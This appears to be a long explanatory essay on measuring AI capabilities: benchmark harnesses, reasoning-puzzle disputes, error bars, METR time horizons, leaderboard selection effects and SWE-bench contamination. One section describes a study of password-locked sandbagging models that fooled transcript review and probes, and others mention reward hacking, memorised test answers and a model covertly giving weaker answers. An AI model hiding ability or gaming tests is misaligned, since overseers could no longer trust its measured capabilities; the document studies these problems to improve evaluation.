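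According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapted score refutes the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra cannot solve these games, but comparing models over time requires the same harness throughout. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence because of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of a better harness. On the standard harness, the rise was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

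### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

With ARC-AGI-3, a later success showed that the earlier failures had come partly from the test. Until there is a success, evaluators face the experimenter's regress, because they have to use the model's results to judge the same test they are using to judge the model. A dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

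The Apple team used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps, and checked every move with simulators. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together without their partner.

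On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder puzzles the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference. The team concluded that these models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

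Within days, Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He objected that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some models had stopped listing moves for this reason. He also pointed out that the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. In the comment's own test, several models did well when asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. Lawsen later said that the comment had started as a joke and contained errors, but anyone can check the point about River Crossing.

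Output limits explain only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), a ten-disk solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed some of the models. The 32,767 moves for 15 disks would not fit. The scoring also counted a whole solution as wrong if it contained one wrong move. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete ten disks in about 36 per cent of attempts and 15 disks almost never. A model that has the right method can therefore score zero on a long puzzle because of occasional slips.

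Later experiments changed one condition at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave models only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported an error-free 20-disk solution of more than a million moves in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They supplied the strategy, divided the task into single moves and chose each move by a vote among repeated runs of a small model.

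The Apple study still supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models from early 2025 became unreliable when they had to write out a long, exact solution, even one well below their output limits. Its results for the larger River Crossing puzzles are not evidence of inability. The million-move solution shows that a different harness can overcome the unreliability, although it tested whether models could carry out a strategy, not whether they could find one. None of this supports a general claim that such models cannot reason.

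### Whether successes or failures are more informative

Bowman advises trusting successes on well-designed tests much more than failures. A failure may come from the wording of the request, and even consistent failure by one model does not show that no other model could succeed. Bowman adds that one success, especially one chosen for a demonstration, is not strong evidence of general ability, since the model may have memorised the example.

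Steven Piantadosi claimed that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. In a reply, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue that a model's failures are more informative than its successes, partly because models find shortcuts to correct answers. Some questions in a popular grammar test check whether a verb agrees with a distant subject, but a model could answer all of these correctly by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence. In an experiment with four-option questions about pictures, models that saw only the answer options chose correctly 52.9 per cent of the time. They scored 65.7 per cent when they saw the pictures and questions too, and guessing would have given 25 per cent.

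Their other reason is that two systems can behave alike but work differently, as digital and analogue clocks do. A child learning English often says "feeled" for "felt", but very rarely invents an irregular form such as "wang" for "winged". Kodner and colleagues report that neural networks had repeatedly failed to reproduce this pattern of errors, even when their accuracy was high. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network learns as a child does, and the wrong pattern of errors is evidence that it doesn't.

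The two views fit different claims. A capability claim is about what a system does, so how it does it doesn't matter as long as the method also works in the other cases the claim covers. Bowman's rule applies to these claims once the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts. Kodner and colleagues have the better rule for claims about how a model works, though they accept that a failure counts only against the particular model and training tested. Safety claims can be of either sort. Failures are weak evidence for a claim of inability, such as "It cannot help to make a nerve agent", but one clear case of deception disproves the claim "It never deceives its users".

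Argyle and colleagues list four possible causes of a failure:

- The task is beyond every language model.
- The task is beyond this particular model.
- Training for good behaviour interferes, for example by making the model refuse a harmless request.
- The researcher has not found the right way to ask.

They warn against mistaking a failure caused by a poor prompt for a limit of the technology, and against spending months on prompts for a model that cannot do the task. Their own examples show how easy the first mistake is to make. In April 2025 they said language models struggled with complex reasoning and logic, among other things. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

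### A control for hidden ability

A model may also fail a test because it is sandbagging, which means performing below its ability, either as its own strategy or because its developer designed it to. Ordinary elicitation relies on the model doing better when it gets the chance, and a sandbagging model might not. Researchers can check whether evaluators would notice sandbagging by using a positive control, a case with a known answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with partners from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

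One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password didn't help with the questions, so the difference in scores with and without it showed how much ability the model was hiding. The rules required this difference to be at least 10 percentage points on one or more tests. The other three models were honest, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

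A second team, which didn't know which models were which, had to find the sandbaggers. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Reading transcripts and changing prompts failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the honest models' odd habits, and the team found the results hard to interpret.

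In the second phase the team could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. One example is too little to teach a subject, so probably the models still had the knowledge and the example changed only how they responded to questions of that kind. The demonstration had to come from the same test. Training on tests where the models were not sandbagging did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse requests.

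Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly in this phase, because a demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too. Ordinary models often have untapped abilities, so an improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do, since the score after training is a better lower bound either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a way to remove sandbagging for now, and consider detection unsolved.

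These models only partly resemble models that start sandbagging on their own, and are closest to a model whose developer deliberately trained it to fool evaluators. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch, because it might write its plan down, or harder to correct, because it might resist the training. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that hidden abilities are easier to recover from password-locked models than from other sandbaggers. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3, and the tests had clear right answers. The study covered only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one team of detectives, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. It is good evidence that reading transcripts may miss hidden ability, and weaker evidence that a single demonstration would uncover it in a model that nobody had trained to sandbag.

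### Limits that the developer imposes

Developers also restrict what their models will do, and a restriction can look like an inability if the user doesn't know about it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against misuse. When users asked about cybersecurity or biology, they saw a notice that a less powerful model was answering. When they asked about developing the most advanced language models, Fable 5 answered less well than it could without telling them.

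The 319-page system card disclosed this, and readers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes objections from AI researchers, developers and policy experts, including some safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing research access in this way "appalling". Critics argued that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them it won't.

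Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The share could be much higher in a test of whether a model can speed up AI development, because such a test may consist largely of the requests that the safeguard targets. Anyone running such a test on the public Fable 5 could have recorded a weakened answer as the best the model could do.

Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly and block few harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" but still defended the restriction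 itself, because it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Under the revised system, Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Programs that connect directly to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a reason, unless their developers have chosen automatic fallback. Evaluators still have to record these fallbacks and refusals, because a cybersecurity test of Fable 5 largely measures Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the two models get similar scores on such tests.

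Anthropic partly avoids the problem in its own tests of dangerous abilities by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even this version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

### Checklist for accepting "it cannot"

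A claim that a model cannot help to make a weapon needs all of these steps. Fewer will do when less is at stake.

1. Get the details of the test. Argyle and colleagues ask for the exact model, the date, the means of access, all the settings and the complete prompts.
2. Check that every task has a solution, that the solution fits within the output limit, and that the scoring accepts all correct answers.
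3. Read a sample of the failures. Look for refusals, misunderstood instructions, missing tools and lost memory, and count these separately from wrong answers.
4. Try several prompts, including some by a person who knows both the subject and the model.
5. Run the model in the harness its developer recommends as well as in a standard one, and give it the tools that a real user would have.
6. Increase the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning, and report how the score changes. If it is still rising when the money runs out, the test has not found the limit.
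7. Ask the developer which safeguards were active, including any that users cannot see. For dangerous abilities, test a version without refusals.
8. Fine-tune the model on a few correct demonstrations from the same test, and see whether the score jumps.
9. Try the whole procedure on a model that is known to be hiding the ability. If the procedure misses it there, a negative result on the real model means little.
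10. State the conclusion with its conditions, for example: "Two specialists spent three weeks on the March release, with code tools and fine-tuning, and it completed none of the 40 tasks."

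## Putting an error margin on the result

Even a thorough test uses only some of the questions it could have used, and other questions would have given a slightly different score. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of 500 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The model has some average score over the whole pool, and the standard error is roughly how far the score on one draw tends to fall from that average. If the questions are independent and each answer is either right or wrong, then for a proportion p correct out of n questions,

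standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

If a model scores 70 per cent on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, here from about 66 to 74 per cent. If an evaluator drew many sets of 500 questions from the same pool and calculated an interval for each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the model's average score for the whole pool. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If a model never fails, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero, so a safety test that finds no failures needs another method.

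The margin accounts only for sampling error. A wrong answer key, a poor harness or reporting only the best of several runs can shift a score by more than 4 points without widening the interval. A narrow interval also isn't evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity).

### Related questions and paired comparisons

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so five questions about one passage carry less information than five unrelated ones. For groups of m questions whose scores have a correlation of r within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of

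√(1 + (m − 1)r)

If questions come in groups of five and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows by a factor of √2.2, or about 1.5, so a margin of 4 points becomes 6. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in several languages, it nearly doubled the standard error.

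A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, adding a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total, because the random variation from which questions were chosen remains.

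Now suppose that model A scores 74 per cent and model B 70 per cent on the same 500 questions. Anyone who treats the two scores as unrelated gets a difference of 4 points with a margin of 5.6 either way, so B might really be the better model. But most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. If A alone answered 50 questions correctly and B alone answered 30, the standard error of the difference is

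√(50 + 30 − 20²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.018

The margin shrinks to 3.5 points, which is small enough to conclude that A is ahead. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question, which requires no extra testing if the evaluator has kept the individual answers.

A leaderboard of ten models has 45 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about two pairs would look different by chance even if all ten models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extended Miller's method to any number of models and tested it on six open models that answered the same 1,497 questions. The results supported claims about the models' ranking only when the analysis both paired their results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

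These statistical methods are not new, but evaluators often skip them. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, evaluation results still largely lack error bars. Those that do appear may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60 per cent below what they should be, so the correct margin is about twice as wide as the one reported.

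### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score means little to someone who has not seen the questions. METR's time horizon uses the time a skilled person needs to do a task, which is a more familiar unit. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and describes how METR collects it. The version of the dataset used in the paper has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR recruits software engineers to attempt the tasks while timed, usually about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a very slow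 attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average.) For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts each task on its own, typically eight times. METR counts successes and ignores how long the model takes, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours.

The next step is to fit a curve. Alexander Barry set out the formula in a March 2026 research note for METR, and it can be rewritten in terms of doublings:

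P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bd)), where d = log₂(h / t)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, so d is the number of times the task would have to double in length to reach the horizon. The slope b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and b that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, d is zero and the formula gives a half.

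The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon. For a success rate of 80 per cent, e^(−bd) must equal a quarter, so d is about 1.39/b. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, this is 2.3 doublings, so a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of about 2.4 hours. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of less than four minutes. Real curves can be flatter: Barry's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80 per cent horizon of about an hour and ten minutes, with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours.

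### Revisions between March 2025 and November 2026

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily exploit the task.

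| | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. For later models, the new tasks made the trend steeper. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while that of the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it updated the set without rigid selection criteria.

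Small changes in a doubling time make a large difference over a year. Doubling every 109 days means roughly a tenfold increase per year, and doubling every 89 days roughly a seventeenfold increase. The estimate fell from 109 to 89 days mainly because the set of tasks changed, and the drop is not evidence that progress had sped up since the earlier estimate. However, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, picked out the faster estimates as the most relevant news in the update and linked the current rate to forecasts that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon.

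On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The software had included regularisation, a penalty on extreme values, which here penalised steep slopes and made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the set, a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length and so gives a longer horizon. The correction reduced recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less.

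The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), explains why the interval is so wide, and declines to take the 12 hours literally. By Cotra's count, the set had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on the longest tasks, the data barely show where the model's success rate falls. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is an extrapolation.

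METR's next revision, on 20 November, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Because the tasks had changed again, the rise in doubling time from 89 days does not show that progress slowed.

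Models did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, which may explain part of the gap.

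### Where the uncertainty comes from

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results becomes the interval, which therefore allows for luck in the attempts and in the choice of tasks.

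Extra attempts at the same task add less information than they seem to. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, if attempts were independent, a model would either pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60 per cent of tasks, but the actual figure was 83 per cent. Eight attempts at one task are like a group of closely related questions, so a new task usually adds more information than another attempt at an old one.

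Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. When he left out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop shows only how much a few tasks can affect the result. Bootstrapping also resamples only the tasks METR already has, so the interval doesn't account for kinds of work missing from the set.

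The interval does not account for errors in the human times. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks rank as the longest partly because their times were overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the 50 per cent horizons of the leading models should be about 30 per cent shorter, although he could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent reduction.

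Other errors in the human times work in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked on a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. This is partly because making every human time too long by the same factor makes every model's horizon too long by that factor too, which leaves the time between doublings unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. It could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

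The estimated horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50 per cent horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

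Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. Their curves predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than METR's type of curve did, with most of the improvement in predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They warn that difficulty may level off or rise steeply again beyond the longest tasks in the set.

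### Critics of the time horizon and METR's replies

The most common complaint is that people read the horizon as a measure of what AI can do at work in general. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the leading models have an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale for 1 September 2026. Naam compares this with internal data from OpenAI and Google, where the central estimates for each company's own research work are about 12 and 9 minutes. The METR figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

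Naam got the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons; METR did not measure it directly. Errors in that conversion, and differences in how each company defines a task, could account for some of the gap. But a ratio above 100 is hard to explain entirely this way, and it fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass automatic tests. Nguyen and Fithian cite two more studies in which the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed at it, one by METR researchers on video understanding and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

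METR accepts much of this criticism. In January 2026, its researcher Thomas Kwa published *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note on misinterpretations of the measure. Barry calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. He also replies that the reasonable alternatives he tried generally leave the results inside the published intervals, which are wide. The open-ended tasks in the November update are a more practical response, since they test some of the work critics said was missing.

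Cotra points out that the horizon can also understate what models can do. By March 2026, AI agents had completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also doubts that length means the same thing for very large projects. A school test with a hundred sums may take 50 minutes, but it consists of a hundred 30-second tasks, and many months-long software projects may likewise be collections of shorter tasks. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might make steady progress on projects of any size, if a person or another model can divide them up well. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing up a six-month project might take two months.

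Every revision has shown a large rise in horizons. In version 1.1, the March 2023 GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Even if its true horizon was at the top of that interval and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom of its own, the horizon grew about 46-fold in just under three years, doubling roughly every six months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated the models' abilities without converting them into human time, the results matched METR's chart almost exactly after rescaling.

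The estimated task length in hours for any one model has been much less stable than the long-term trend, and so has the size of any acceleration since 2024. All the published versions are consistent with the claim that, on METR's automatically scored software tasks, the length of task that the best models complete half the time has doubled at least every seven months or so since 2019. A company that wants to delegate a day's work needs to know the success rate on its own tasks, and for most purposes it will want a rate well above half.

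## Checking whether training has reached the test

Developers train and choose their models partly by test scores, which favours errors that raise those scores. The usual error margin doesn't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in the 1970s, when he observed in work on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

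A score reflects ability plus everything else that affects the result. Among models that nobody has tuned to a test, a higher score usually goes with more ability. Once a developer works to raise the score, training and selection raise whatever is easiest to raise, which may not be the ability. A score can rise without the ability in at least four ways:

- The model saw the test's questions or answers during training (contamination).
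- The model practised on tasks built to resemble the test.
- The developer tested many versions and kept the one with the best score.
- The model learned to exploit the scoring rule (reward hacking).

### Choosing the best of many versions

Selection can inflate a score even if no version has ever seen the test. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good versions of a model and tests each one once. Each score differs from the true value by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

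expected inflation = 1.87 × 2 ≈ 3.7 points

The multiplier is 0.56 with two versions, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with 50, so the first few extra versions add most of the inflation.

Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true ability varies between versions with standard deviation t and the noise has standard deviation s, the genuine share of the lead is

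t² / (t² + s²)

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model and picks the one with the highest score. If the versions' true abilities and the random errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen version will lead the average by about 5.3 points, and half of that lead will be luck. To remove the luck, the developer can test the chosen version again on new questions and report only the second score. Repeating the old questions is a weaker check, because those questions may happen to suit the chosen version.

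*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model. Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and Google had ten between January and March. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models also compete there.

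Researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model as an experiment. One scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could do such testing. It rejected the paper's simulation of the gains from private testing, saying the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily. The simulation is also weak evidence because the paper reports its results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users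 vote.

LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from such differences. The copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would look about 21 points better than it was. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of only about 5 points, probably because it assumes more votes per version.

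LMArena is right that votes cast after release act as a fresh test, but if the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones would only roughly halve the inflation. LMArena said that if more than ten versions had been tested at the same time, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private result and limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time.

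### SWE-bench Verified and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR compared with maintainers' judgements, is a subset of SWE-bench, which dates from 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts from a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already dealt with, and the model gets the code as it was before their fix. Tests that the model does not see then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

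Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems. OpenAI also used such tests to track how well its models could act on their own. The benchmark became a standard part of model announcements.

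By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI looked into whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks:

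- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 per cent is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI says in its opening summary that all 82 had tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown attributes flaws in only 54.3 per cent of the audited tasks to overly narrow or broad tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and cites the group's earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks contained errors.

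Faulty tests can reward models that have memorized the answers, even though such tests should lower scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the software project Django, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django.

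OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and could try different approaches for up to 15 turns. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so its evidence shows that the models had seen some of the test, but not how much this affected their scores.

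In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the effect. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, changing the order of the code and rewriting the part near the bug without changing what it did. They also reworded the bug reports. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, they applied it to tasks created after the models' release. Scores on those tasks held steady, although the models needed more steps.

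Familiarity is therefore the most likely reason for the drop, but not all familiarity is cheating. A programmer who knows Django well will fix its bugs faster, and a model's knowledge of Django is useful to people who work on that project. A company with private code should give more weight to the score on the disguised projects.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Aleithan and colleagues that in about a third of successful solutions, the bug report or its comments already contained the answer.

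OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had questioned models about both benchmarks and found fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30 per cent of those tasks were also broken.

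### Practice on similar tasks

A model can gain from practice on similar tasks without seeing any of the test's own questions. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles like those in Mitchell's study, and the model then scored 94 per cent on the private puzzles. The score is good evidence that it can solve puzzles of this type, but weaker evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules in general. It scored 69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor for which it had no specific training. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 38 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and, according to Anthropic, had also trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so practice on those puzzles doesn't explain the improvement between the two models.

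A developer can fairly reply that practice is the purpose of training. Medical students practise on past cases to get better at diagnosing real patients. Training an AI system on a skill is likewise legitimate when the skill carries over to the other cases that the claim covers.

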